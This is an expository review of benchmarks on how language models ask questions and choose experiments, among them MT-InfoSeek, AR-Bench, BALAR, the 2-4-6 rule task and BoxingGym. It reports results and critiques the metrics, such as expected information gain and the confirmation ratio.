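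The MT-InfoSeek test accounts for guessing in two ways. Each problem comes in several versions that start with the same facts but have different answers, so a model cannot succeed by always guessing the most likely answer. Besides accuracy, the test also measures final sufficiency, which is whether the facts the model has gathered determine the answer, regardless of what it then answers.

The two measures can differ widely. On logic problems with three missing facts, Gemini-3-Flash answered 67.5% correctly but gathered sufficient facts in only 40.5%. If it had tossed a coin whenever its facts were insufficient, it would have been right about 70% of the time, so its accuracy above 40% is about what guessing would produce.

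### Several missing facts

MT-InfoSeek has 5,251 problems in logic, maths, gene regulation, medicine and Twenty Questions, with up to four missing facts. Its main comparison covers models from 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash. Neither this test nor QuestBench measured how well people do.

The models usually recognised when a logic problem was missing just one fact. GPT-5 gave the right number of missing facts for 93.5% of these problems, but for only 50% of problems missing two facts and 25.5% of those missing three. When two facts were missing, models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

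Some of this may come from the wording. The prompt asked for "the MINIMUM number of additional attributes that must be known", but the correct answer was the number needed in the worst case. If Alice is stubborn only when she is both jittery and strange, learning that she isn't jittery is enough to show that she isn't stubborn. A model that answers "one" may have given the number for the best case.

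Next, the models had to name the missing facts without asking anything. They could choose up to four, and an answer counted only if it matched the minimal sufficient set exactly. No model succeeded in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts or 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little. Exact matching is strict, since a model that adds one unnecessary fact as a precaution scores zero. When one fact was missing, GPT-5 named only that fact in 31% of problems, but included it in its list in 64.5%.

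### Does the one-question score set a ceiling?

Li and colleagues argue that a model's accuracy on problems with one missing fact is an upper bound on its accuracy on problems with several. They reason that a problem with k missing facts becomes a problem with one missing fact after k − 1 good questions, and the model still has to get the last question right.

When told that exactly one fact was missing, GPT-5 named it in 58.5% of problems. If it found each of three missing facts independently at that rate, it would get all three right 20% of the time. When GPT-5 had to name three missing facts at once, it found the exact set in 16.5% of problems.

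Huang and colleagues also tested the models in a conversation, where a model could continue after asking a wrong question. The models asked one question at a time, up to ten, and decided when to answer. They did not know how many facts were missing. A program always gave the least helpful reply consistent with the hidden answer, so that models could not rely on lucky replies to reduce the number of questions they needed.

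| Questioner | Names the fact at once, one missing | Sufficient, one missing | Sufficient, three missing | Correct, three missing | Questions, three missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.5% | 100% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 4.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 32.5% | 97.8% | 90.3% | 95.3% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.0% | 98.3% | 85.8% | 93.5% | 5.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 78.0% | 94.5% | 40.5% | 67.5% | 2.8 |
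| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 32.0% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 61.8% | 3.7 |

*Logic problems, from Huang and colleagues. "Sufficient" is the share of tasks in which the model gathered enough facts to determine the answer. In the first column, the model knew that exactly one fact was missing.*

GPT-5 gathered sufficient facts in 95.5% of tasks with three missing facts, far above the 58.5% ceiling that one-question accuracy was supposed to set. So one-question accuracy limits how often a model can ask a perfect series of questions, but not how often it can get the information it needs. Problems with one missing fact are still easier than those with three for every model in the table when extra questions are allowed for both.

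The one-question score does not rank the models correctly. Gemini-3-Flash was the best at naming a single missing fact, but with three missing it asked only 2.8 questions on average, fewer than the three it needed even if every question was right. GPT-5 asked too many questions, continuing after it had enough information in 82% of its tasks with three missing facts. There is no penalty for redundant questions here, as in Battleship. Still, GPT-5 asked only 4.7 questions on average to find three facts, far fewer than it would take to ask about everything.

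### Recovering from a wrong question

Huang and colleagues compared two groups of conversations about logic problems with two or three missing facts. In the first group, the model's first question was about a fact in the minimal sufficient set. In the second, its first question was not about a fact in the set, but its second was. The second group ended with sufficient facts almost as often as the first. The difference was at most 5 percentage points for 12 of the 14 models and at most 10 for the other two.

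The comparison leaves out conversations in which the second question also failed, so the second group includes only cases where the model had already recovered. It shows that a wasted question does little harm when enough questions remain, but not that models usually recover.

Models were more likely to recover from a first question about the wrong facts if their written reasoning beforehand had mentioned asking about the right ones. General remarks that more information was needed did not predict recovery.

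When three facts were missing, final sufficiency was more closely related to how many questions a model asked than to how good its early questions were. Across the models, the correlation between final sufficiency and the share of correct questions in the first three turns was 0.60 with one missing fact and −0.05 with three. The correlation between final sufficiency and the number of questions rose from 0.19 with one missing fact to 0.66 with three.

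### Stopping too early

If stopping early is the problem, making a model continue should help. In another experiment with three missing facts, Huang and colleagues rejected any answer the model gave before asking its third question and asked it to keep going, but still let it choose its own questions.

| Questioner | Sufficient, free to stop | Sufficient, at least three questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 27.5% | 53.2% |
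| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 56.0% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B, high effort | 81.8% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 88.7% |

*Logic problems with three missing facts, from Huang and colleagues. The last two increases could be due to chance.*

Qwen3-30B evidently could find many of the missing facts but answered before looking for them. The rejection also indicated that its facts were insufficient, and the model then asked more questions than the rule required. The experiment did not include Gemini-3-Flash, which had much more room to improve than GPT-5-mini.

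The original maths problems, extended to several missing numbers, are nearly saturated. GPT-5-mini obtained sufficient information in at least 99.8% of them, whether one number was missing or four. Huang and colleagues therefore generated harder problems with longer chains of equations and irrelevant quantities. GPT-5-mini solved all of these, but Qwen3-30B obtained sufficient information in only 46% of those with a single missing number. It asked an average of 0.46 questions per problem, none of them redundant, so it asked the right question in 46% of the problems and failed the rest because it asked nothing.

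Not every model scores near the ceiling, even on the original problems. When four numbers were missing, gpt-oss-120B at medium effort asked 2.4 questions on average and had enough information in 60% of cases.

In the gene regulation problems, each gene is either on or off, and rules determine how the genes switch one another. The model has to predict the state the network settles into, or the final value of one gene, and can ask about the starting values of the others. When the target was one gene and four values were missing, GPT-5 asked an average of 2.9 questions and had enough information in only 51.5% of tasks. In 84% of these tasks, there were at most ten genes to ask about, so asking about all of them would have been enough.

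Gemini-3.1-Pro reached 90.5% on the same tasks but only 38% on logic problems with three missing facts, where GPT-5 reached 95.5%. When a model stops asking questions therefore depends on the kind of problem, and a score from one domain is a poor guide to another.

### The order of questions in a diagnosis

For the medical problems, Huang and colleagues turned 59 diagnostic procedures from a textbook and clinical guidelines into decision trees. The tree for pelvic pain, for example, starts with whether the pain is acute or chronic, which determines the next examination. The model being tested is given the first findings and has to obtain the last one to four before it chooses a recommendation. It gets a list of permitted questions, some of them irrelevant, but not the tree. Another language model answers its questions. In a check of 200 replies, 7% clearly matched the wrong question.

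Gemini-3-Flash did best here, with 78% correct recommendations when four findings were missing and the list had ten irrelevant questions. GPT-5 reached 66%.

Models did better when they asked for findings in the order of the tree, even among cases in which they obtained every finding. With three findings missing, GPT-5-mini recommended the right action in 82% of the 61 cases where it obtained them all in the right order, and in 62% of the 60 where it obtained them all in the wrong order. Huang and colleagues conclude that asking in the wrong order lowers accuracy.

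The comparison does not establish this, because the models chose the order. A model that can reproduce the textbook procedure is likely to ask in the right order and also to give the recommendation that follows. The findings determine the same recommendation in any order. Isolating the effect of order would require giving the same model the same findings in different orders.

A further experiment suggests that much of the difficulty was in not knowing the procedure. When the prompt included all 59 procedures word for word, GPT-5-mini's accuracy with three missing findings rose from 56% to 88%. It was then correct 98% of the time when it obtained all the findings in the right order and 93% when it obtained them all in the wrong order, though only 15 cases were in the wrong order. For gpt-oss-20B the gap remained larger, at 75% against 63%. Even with the procedures in the prompt, models often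 answered before they had all the findings.

### Different guessers, the same conversation

In Twenty Questions, the model makes up its own questions, so there is no fixed set of missing facts. Huang and colleagues instead scored each question by the share of the remaining uncertainty it was expected to remove. A program kept a list of 405 common animals, places, foods and objects and updated the probability of each after every answer. To test the score, a person who could not see it compared 200 pairs of questions and preferred the higher-scoring question in 76.5% of pairs.

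On these common items, questions from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were almost equally informative, with each expected to remove about 20% of the remaining uncertainty. But GPT-5 named the right item in 54% of games and GPT-5-mini in 42%. Wrong answers from the answerer don't explain the failures, because when two other models agreed on a definite yes or no, the answerer gave the same reply 99.9% of the time.

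When several models had to name the item from the same finished conversations, the stronger models named it correctly more often. The difference must come from how they used the answers. Some games therefore fail even after good questions, but the result does not show what share of all failures happen this way.

Qwen3-4B asks fairly informative questions but rarely wins. In one game, it had learned that the item was something like a bear, but it returned to candidates that this ruled out and guessed wrong. In another, it kept asking about material and chemistry when asking about the item's function would have identified it.

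As progress slowed in the later turns, most models also asked questions that were harder to answer with a plain yes or no. Replies such as "partially" or "not applicable" can still help tell candidates apart, and several of the stronger models remained competitive despite receiving many of them.

The scoring may explain part of the slowdown, because the player could not see which candidates the program was counting. The same was true in Guess My City when the list was hidden.

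## Detective cases, situation puzzles and number guessing

The answerers so far have tried to tell the truth, although some made mistakes. A detective can't count on this, because suspects may lie or leave things out. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, included such suspects in AR-Bench, a collection of 6,040 puzzles. The questioner has 25 turns before it must give its final answer. There are three games:

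- **Detective cases:** the model reads about a murder and five suspects, and puts each question to one of them. It has to name the murderer, and a blind guess is right 20% of the time.
- **Situation puzzles:** the model has to explain a strange story by asking yes/no questions. In one, a family receives a letter from a man who was buried months ago. He had faked his death to escape from criminals and the police.
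- **Number guessing:** the hidden number has four different digits. After each guess, the model learns how many digits are in the right place and how many belong in a different place.

The test set had 100 puzzles of each kind. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from 2024, played the suspects in the detective cases and answered questions about the situation puzzles. A simple program responded to the number guesses.

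### Suspects who mislead

In the detective cases, the murderer has a motive, an opportunity and access to the weapon. Three other suspects each lack one of these, and the fifth has no connection to the crime. In one published case, the fifth suspect is instructed to pick up details from the detective's questions and use them to look guilty.

If the suspect's replies depend only on the conversation and not on who committed the murder, asking them about the crime has an expected information gain (EIG) of zero, however incriminating the reply sounds. This makes the replies different from ones with random errors. They can reveal only the suspect's role. Recognising that role rules the suspect out, leaving four possible murderers instead of five, which gives 0.32 bits of information.

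Other suspects can be unhelpful without lying. In the same case, the librarian heard the murderer arguing with the victim and later saw her leave looking upset. When GPT-4o asked whether the librarian had noticed anything unusual that evening, the librarian replied that everything had seemed normal. Zhou and colleagues give this as an example of a vague question. But the case description places the murder in the evening, while the murderer's story places it at 4:30 in the afternoon. The researchers found that GPT-4o misread the timeline in 31% of its failed detective cases, and the conflicting times in this puzzle made that mistake easy to make.

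### Results by model

Final answers in detective cases and number guessing are scored as right or wrong. In situation puzzles, the score measures how many characters the answer shares with the true explanation. A second score tracks progress in the detective cases and situation puzzles. Each case or puzzle has a list of key questions about the facts behind the solution, and another model judges what share of them the conversation has answered.

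| Questioner | Murderer named | Key questions, detective | Character overlap, situation puzzles | Key questions, situation puzzles | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | – | 67% | – | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 51% | 63% | 44% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 44% | 41% | 41% | 6% |
| QwQ-32B | 57% | – | 49% | – | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 43% | 46% | 55% | 39% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40% | 43% | 54% | 32% | 8% |
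| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 43% | 43% | 29% | 0% |

*Results after 25 turns, from Zhou and colleagues. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and QwQ-32B is the only one with built-in reasoning. The people were undergraduates in a small trial.*

Progress slowed as the games went on. The average process score rose by 7.7 percentage points between turns 5 and 10 but by only 2.5 between turns 20 and 25. In the detective cases, better questioning did not always lead to better answers. GPT-4o-mini answered fewer of the key questions than GPT-4o but correctly identified the murderer in more cases.

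### How many guesses a number needs

Number guessing allows an exact comparison. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible numbers, or 12.30 bits of uncertainty. Every first guess with four different digits is equally good, and it divides the numbers as follows:

| Digits in the right place | 0 misplaced | 1 misplaced | 2 misplaced | 3 misplaced | 4 misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 1,440 | 1,260 | 264 | 9 |
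| 1 | 480 | 720 | 216 | 8 | – |
| 2 | 180 | 72 | 6 | – | – |
| 3 | 24 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 1 | – | – | – | – |

*How many of the 5,040 numbers would produce each reply to a first guess.*

Because the hidden number determines the reply, the expected information gain is the entropy of the 14 replies in the table, 2.77 bits. If the replies were equally likely, the entropy would be 3.81 bits.

The number of possible replies limits how quickly anyone can win. Thirteen of the 14 possible replies leave the game unfinished, so a strategy can find at most one number on its first guess, 13 on its second, 169 on its third and 2,197 on its fourth. The remaining 2,660 numbers need at least five guesses, so even the best strategy averages at least about 4.5 guesses.

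A simple strategy always wins within 17 guesses. The player guesses 0123, 1234, 2345 and so on, wrapping around to 9012. Consecutive guesses share three digits, so after ten guesses the player can compare the replies to work out which four digits the number contains. The player then finds the position of each digit in turn, using digits known to be absent as fillers. This takes at most six guesses, and the player names the number with one more.

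GPT-4o found only 35% of the numbers within 25 guesses, even though the replies to 25 random guesses would leave only one possible number more than 99.9% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also gave five models the same records of games played by Llama-3.1-70B. The models named the right number in only 7% or 8% of the games. Either Llama's guesses were much less informative than random ones, or the models couldn't work out what the replies implied. There is some evidence for both. Models often repeated guesses that contained wrong digits, and GPT-4o misunderstood the replies in 61% of its failed games. Counting how many of the 5,040 numbers fit each record would distinguish between the two explanations.

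### What prompting, search and training changed

The process score for number guessing gives one point for each digit in the right place and half a point for each correct digit in the wrong place, then divides the total by four. A random guess scores 25% on average. Llama-3.1-8B scored 25% at turn 5 and 29% at turn 25, so it had learned almost nothing about the number.

This score measures how close a guess is, not how informative it is. A first guess with no correct digits scores zero but rules out all but 360 numbers, a realised gain of 3.81 bits. A first guess whose only correct digit is misplaced scores 12.5% but gains only 1.81 bits.

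The researchers' search method has the same problem. At each turn the model proposes three questions, and a program picks one. In number guessing, the program prefers the guess with the most correct digits, and in situation puzzles it prefers a question whose answer is yes. Both rules judge a question by its reply, so they favour questions that happen to get a good one. Even with this help, Llama-3.1-70B found only 14% of the numbers.

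| Method | Murderer named, 8B | Key questions, 8B | Murderer named, 70B | Key questions, 70B | Number found, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 31% | 43% | 40% | 43% | 8% |
| With worked examples | 32% | 44% | 61% | 47% | 9% |
| Search | 45% | 44% | 40% | 44% | 14% |
| Training on good questions | 62% | 35% | 59% | 48% | 0% |
| Training on pairs of questions | 39% | 37% | 53% | 51% | 6% |

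*Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, from Zhou and colleagues. Key questions are those in the detective cases.*

The training data came from this search, and a question counted as good if the process score rose after it. Training on pairs of better and worse guesses raised Llama-3.1-8B's process score from 29% to 48%, meaning its final guesses were closer to the hidden number, but it found only one number in 100. After training on good questions alone, it found none. The researchers attribute this to memorisation, since the examples contained guesses without the reasoning behind them. Rewarding closeness may also have contributed.

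In the detective cases, training on good questions doubled Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, although its conversations covered less of the case. GPT-4o wrote all the cases to the same plan, so the model may have learned to recognise how murderers are described. Testing the trained model without letting it ask questions would check this.

Other changes helped less. Uncertainty of Thoughts, which simulates future questions and answers, reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in the detective cases to 10%, half the accuracy expected from blind guessing. Allowing Llama-3.1-70B 100 turns instead of 25 raised its success at number guessing from 8% to 18% but did not clearly improve its results in the other games.

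### Scoring an explanation

Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026) object in *BALAR* that the character-overlap score for situation puzzles ignores the order of the characters, so the correct explanation with its letters shuffled into nonsense would get a perfect score. The results also give reason to doubt the score. With worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B scored 67%, the same as people, although its conversations answered only 40% of the key questions.

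They instead asked a language model judge whether the answer follows from the true explanation, and whether the true explanation follows from the answer. The answer passes if at least one follows from the other and the judge finds no contradiction in either direction. This test accepts paraphrases and rejects nonsense, but it can accept answers that say too little. "The man was still alive" follows from the explanation of the letter, so it could pass without saying why he disappeared.

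### How BALAR chooses questions

Like BED-LLM, BALAR calculates the EIG of each question outside the model. It doesn't need a list of complete explanations, which would be hard to write for a situation puzzle. It builds hypotheses from smaller parts:

1. The model lists unresolved aspects of the problem, each with a few possible values. For a patient with headaches, these might be whether the cause is vascular (yes or no) and whether the pattern is episodic, chronic or acute. The six combinations are the hypotheses.
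2. The model labels each value "likely", "neutral" or "unlikely". The program turns the labels into weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and rescales them into probabilities.
3. The model writes questions and uses the same labels for how likely each answer is under each value. In detective cases it does this separately for each suspect, so the labels can allow for one who would lie.
4. The program asks the question with the highest EIG, choosing the suspect as well if there are several.
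5. The model labels how well the reply fits each possible answer, and the program updates the belief.
6. If the remaining questions are unlikely to reduce the uncertainty enough in the turns left, the model adds another aspect and new questions.

The program stops when its confidence is high enough or it runs out of turns. The model then gives the final answer, using the conversation and the most probable hypothesis.

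The weights limit how much each answer changes the probabilities. Suppose an aspect has two equally likely values, and a "yes" is likely under one and unlikely under the other. A clear "yes" raises the probability of the first value from 50% to only 68%, and a second such answer raises it to 82%. One lie therefore can't rule out the true value. But the EIG measures expected information about the aspects the model chose, so a question can score well even if its answer has no bearing on who committed the murder.

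### What BALAR gains

With Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, BALAR scored 14.6% higher in relative terms than the best competing method on detective cases and 38.5% higher on situation puzzles. On detective cases, that means about 47 correct answers out of 100 instead of 41, a difference that could be due to chance. With Llama-3.1-8B, BALAR did not beat the best competing method on situation puzzles.

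These results use the settings that worked best on the test cases. When Echarghaoui and colleagues chose the settings on one half of the cases and tested them on the other, BALAR stayed ahead in four of six comparisons.

In the detective cases with Qwen2.5-32B, the suspect to whom the program gave the highest probability was the murderer 63% of the time, but the model's final answer was right only 47% of the time. In a set of 140 medical cases, the model was more accurate than the program, at 74% compared with 63%.

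The choice of question also affected accuracy in the medical cases. In a version with at most ten questions, picking by EIG led to 68% correct answers, compared with 61% when the model picked from the same questions and 52% when the choice was random. The 7-point advantage over the model's own choice could be due to chance.

BALAR's advantage over other methods is harder to interpret. Its relative gain of 30.5% on the medical cases implies that the best competitor scored about 56%. But in another experiment, Qwen2.5-32B chose the right answer 67.5% of the time from conversations in which an untrained Llama-3.1-8B typically asked only two or three different questions in 25 turns. The competing methods may therefore have scored poorly for reasons other than their questions.

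### Newer models with limited questions

*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 46 situation puzzles. The models had 20 turns, each of which they could use to ask a question or propose an explanation. A judge, Grok-4.1-fast, answered questions with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant" and decided whether to accept the explanation. Gemini-3-flash solved 30.4% of the puzzles, GPT-5-mini 17.4% and Qwen3-max 4.3%. No model solved any puzzle without asking questions.

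Gemini-3-flash solved 17.4% of the puzzles with five turns, so the next 15 turns added 13 percentage points. The researchers did not test people on these puzzles, so the low scores do not show how far the models are from human performance. Scores changed with the judge, but the models' ranking stayed mostly the same.

One published game shows how a player can waste turns. In the puzzle, a man who has always shared a bed with his two brothers kills one of them after the other dies. The player asked about one specific motive after another, such as whether the surviving brother took up too much space, and got four "no" answers in a row. It then asked whether the motive had to do with the habit of sleeping in the middle. The "yes" pointed it toward the answer, and it solved the puzzle on its last turn. It could have asked this broader question first, and it had used an earlier turn to check that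 the bed was a real piece of furniture.

The same six models attempted 52 hard maths problems, where they could ask the judge whether an intermediate claim was true. Grok-4.1-fast solved 76.9%. All the models did better this way than with repeated independent attempts that used roughly as much text. However, the judge had the solution, so its replies gave the models information they lacked in the independent attempts.

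*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can plan all their questioning in advance by writing a program that must find hidden information within a fixed number of queries. In a simple example, the program has to find the third zero in a hidden list of eight zeros and ones, and each query can ask for the sum of any stretch of the list. The sum of the first four entries shows which half contains the third zero, and two more queries find its position. In some problems, the answerer can change the hidden information as long as it still fits all earlier replies, so the program can't rely on lucky guesses.

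The 322 problems come from programming competitions. Gemini 3 Pro solved 55% on average with a single attempt and GPT-5.2 solved 54%, but on the hard problems they solved 37% and 34%. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 33% overall with reasoning and 15% without it.

Exceeding the query limit accounted for 12% of Gemini 3 Pro's failures and 10% of GPT-5.2's, while wrong answers accounted for more than 60% of each model's. Poor queries may cause more failures than those that exceed the limit, because a program can stay within it but learn too little to answer correctly. When the researchers revealed the hidden information at the start, success rates rose but wrong answers remained the most common failure, so much of the difficulty lies in the algorithms themselves.

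## Choosing tests: rule discovery and laboratory experiments

In an experiment, the question is a test and the answer is its result. Usually nobody supplies a list of hypotheses, so the questioner has to think of possible explanations as well as tests that would distinguish between them.

### The 2-4-6 task

In a study published in 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason gave 29 people a small version of this problem. He told them that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. After each triple, they learned whether it fitted. They had up to 45 minutes, could announce a rule at any time, and could carry on if it was wrong. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

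People tend to start with a narrower guess, such as "increasing by two", and test triples like 6-8-10. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) explains that someone who only tests triples that increase by two can never discover the mistake, because they are all in increasing order too. Testing 2-4-7 would reveal the mistake at once.

Six of the 29 people got the rule right on their first announcement, and 21 found it eventually. All 29 also wrote down a reason for each triple, so Wason could compare the number of triples that contradicted their current guess with the number that fitted it. The ratio was 1.79 for people whose first announcement was right and 0.24 for the others. Wason thought the others were looking for confirmation, a habit psychologists now call confirmation bias.

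### When a test should fit the guess

Klayman and Ha object that testing cases you expect to succeed is often sensible. It fails in Wason's task because Wason chose a rule broader than most people's guesses. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, only testing a case that fits the guess can expose the error.

Suppose the guess is "increasing by two" and the only rival rule is equally likely. If the rival is "increasing numbers", both rules predict a "yes" for 3-5-7, so the expected information gain (EIG) of this test is zero. They predict different answers for 2-4-8, so its EIG is 1 bit. If the rival is "consecutive even numbers", the EIG is 1 bit for 3-5-7 and zero for 2-4-8.

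| Rival to "increasing by two" | 3-5-7 (fits the guess) | 2-4-8 (contradicts it) |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers (broader) | 0 | 1 |
| Consecutive even numbers (narrower) | 1 | 0 |
| Three even numbers (overlapping) | 1 | 1 |
| All three rivals, with four equally likely rules | 1 | 1 |

*EIG in bits.*

When all four rules are possible, the two tests together always identify the right one, so the best plan here includes one test of each kind. A test of either kind can also be useless. All four rules allow 6-8-10 and none allows 9-5-1, so testing either of these two triples has an EIG of zero, although 9-5-1 is counted in the ratio as an attempt to disprove the guess.

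### Language models and hidden rules

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of the task to eight models from 2024 and 2025, testing three of them both with and without reasoning. They used 16 rules, and every starting triple fitted four of them. For example, 97-67-37 fits "all prime", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". Each model played 80 games of 45 turns, alternating between guessing the rule and testing a triple. A game counted as a success if any guess was right, but the model never learned whether its guesses were right.

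To calculate the ratio, another model turned each guess into a Python function, and a program checked whether the next triple fitted that guess. Besides a plain prompt, the researchers tried two prompts based on studies of people. The "opposites" prompt told the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. The "two rules" prompt asked for one rule for the triples that fit the hidden rule, called DAX, and another for those that don't, called MED.

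| Questioner | Reasoning | Plain prompt | Opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 73%, 0.66 | 78%, 0.75 | 78%, 0.77 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 50%, 0.36 | 59%, 0.37 | 58%, 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 41%, 0.14 | 61%, 0.54 | 60%, 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | yes | 35%, 0.32 | 46%, 0.48 | 50%, 0.61 |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 34%, 0.19 | 48%, 0.26 | 58%, 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 21%, 0.15 | 36%, 0.35 | 40%, 0.55 |
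| Qwen3-32B | no | 33%, 0.50 | 36%, 0.63 | 10%, 0.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 23%, 0.72 | 29%, 0.90 | 13%, 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 21%, 0.37 | 38%, 0.50 | 20%, 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | no | 11%, 0.25 | 16%, 0.17 | 14%, 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 6%, 0.35 | 6%, 0.30 | 8%, 0.57 |

*Success rate, then the ratio of tests that contradict the current guess to tests that fit it, from Jhaveri and colleagues.*

Every ratio is below 1, so all the models mostly tested triples that fitted their guess. Under the plain prompt, GPT-4o gained nothing from its tests, since all nine of its successes were first guesses made before it had tested anything.

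### What the ratio can show

Across models and prompts, higher ratios went with higher success rates, and Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that reducing confirmation bias helps models find the rule. But turning on reasoning raised the success rates of all three Qwen3 models while sharply lowering their ratios. Results within models were also mixed under the plain prompt. Of the ten questioners that solved any games after testing, six had a higher ratio in solved games than in unsolved ones, and four had a lower ratio.

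The ratio describes how a model tends to test its guesses. It cannot measure whether a test was informative, because that depends on which other rules are still possible. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's objection but say that their own hidden rules are generally broad. Some are narrow, though, such as "all prime". If the model guesses "all positive" for that rule, only a triple that fits the guess can show that it is wrong, such as 9-8-4, which is positive but not all prime.

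Someone who knew the four rules that fit 97-67-37 could always identify the right one with two tests, 9-8-4 and 4-7-9. The models had 45 tests but did not know the four rules, so much of the difficulty may have been thinking of the right rule. Calculating the EIG of each test over the four rules would help separate this difficulty from that of choosing informative tests.

### Changing how models test

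For the six questioners with reasoning, the average success rate rose from 42% with the plain prompt to 55% with the opposites prompt and 57% with the two-rules prompt. Without reasoning, it rose from 19% to 25% with the opposites prompt but fell to 13% with the two-rules prompt.

Having two rules may help by prompting a search for examples of both, rather than attempts to disprove either. Klayman and Ha describe an earlier experiment in which the DAX and MED labels greatly improved people's success at Wason's task. Those people looked for examples of both rules but ran even fewer tests that they expected to fail. In the models' games, a triple chosen as an example of MED counts as contradicting the DAX guess, so the ratio can rise even if the model is no more inclined to disprove its guess.

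The prompts can also change which kinds of rules a model discovers. With two rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on rules about positive and negative numbers rose from 6 of 15 games to 14, but its success on rules about odd and even numbers fell from 13 of 15 to 8.

Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on tests produced with the opposites prompt. Training Qwen3-8B on tests from the larger Qwen3-32B almost tripled its success rate under the plain prompt. After training on its own tests, Qwen3-8B also got better at correcting its maths. With up to five retries after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, up from 33% before training. The researchers did not train a comparison model on its own answers to the plain prompt, so some of this gain may come from the extra training rather than from learning to test differently.

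### Which objects switch on the machine?

Developmental psychologists study causal learning with a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Either any one blicket is enough to light it, or all the blickets must be on it together. With three objects, *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) counts eleven possible arrangements, seven in which one blicket is enough and four that require a combination. The paper compares children's choices with a policy that always takes the action with the highest expected information gain (EIG).

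If the arrangements are equally likely, testing one object has an EIG of 0.95 bits, because the machine would light up under four of the eleven. Testing two together has the same EIG. Testing all three together has an EIG of zero, because the machine always lights up. If no object works alone, only the four combinations remain, and further tests of single objects are redundant.

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), language-model agents played games with five objects. Every agent solved every game in which one blicket was enough, so only the games that required a combination could reveal differences between the agents.

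Jhaveri and colleagues used four or eight objects and added a third rule, under which the machine lights up only if exactly one blicket is on it. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning, the opposites prompt raised the success rate from 57% to 86% and the ratio from 0.54 to 1.31. Without reasoning, the model also ran relatively more tests that contradict its guess (the ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.33), but its success rate fell from 64% to 56%, which suggests that it could not use the results.

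Misleading data make causal questions even harder. In one game in *CausalGame* (2026), the agent sees only the drones that survived, which can give a false impression of what makes a drone survive. None of the agents tested showed reliable causal thinking.

### Experiments scored by expected information gain

Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, calculate the EIG of the experiments that models choose. They built ten simulated settings, such as locating the source of a signal or finding out how a person weighs money now against more money later. In each setting, the experimenters know the form of the underlying model, and the hypotheses are the possible values θ of its unknown numbers. For an experiment d, a program draws a value θ₀ from the belief, simulates a result y and averages over many repetitions:

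EIG ≈ average of log [ p(y | θ₀, d) / average of p(y | θ, d) over other draws of θ ]

The fraction compares how likely the result is under the value that produced it with how likely it is under other values. If every value predicts the result equally well, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the result provides no information about which value is correct.

A model's score is its regret, the gap between the expected information gain (EIG) of the experiment it chooses and that of the best of 100 random experiments. Of six models from 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4o had the lowest regret. Qwen2.5-32B had higher regret but predicted new results well in some settings, so a model that predicts well can still choose less informative experiments.

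After ten experiments, the models often predicted better when the prompt hid what the setting was about. Sometimes a model started with a strong assumption, such as that a signal faded symmetrically around the origin, and kept it despite further experiments. An experiment does not earn a higher EIG for testing such an assumption, because the EIG calculation already uses the correct form of the statistical model.

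In *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), a program chooses the experiments instead of the language model. GPT-5.6 Luna proposes equations that might explain the data. The program fits them, weights them by how well they perform, and picks the experiment for which their predictions differ most. This difference approximates the EIG. When the equations predict badly, the program prompts the model for new ones, so the method doesn't rely on a fixed list of hypotheses that may not include the right one.

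In simulations of enzyme reactions, diabetes patients and neurons, this method predicted the results of new experiments better than GPT-5.6 Luna did when it predicted directly from the data. The method kept its advantage when both used the same experiments, so better choices of experiment cannot fully explain it. The analysis can also greatly affect accuracy. From the same ten recordings of a simulated neuron, a model that allowed for randomness in the cell had a prediction error of 0.38, compared with 7.41 for one that did not.

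### Finding a faulty gene

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) separates the choice of experiments from the use of their results. The study uses 60 simulated organisms, each with 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. In each, one gene is stuck at high or low activity, or one signal is always on. The agent can raise, lower or block genes and activate signals. It then names the fault and proposes a treatment.

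The seven models, which ranged from GPT-4o to 2026's Claude Opus 4.6, were all better at treatment than at diagnosis. Opus 4.6 restored all 20 medium-difficulty organisms to health but identified only 55% of the faults. This is possible because changing a gene further down the chain can compensate for a fault without revealing it.

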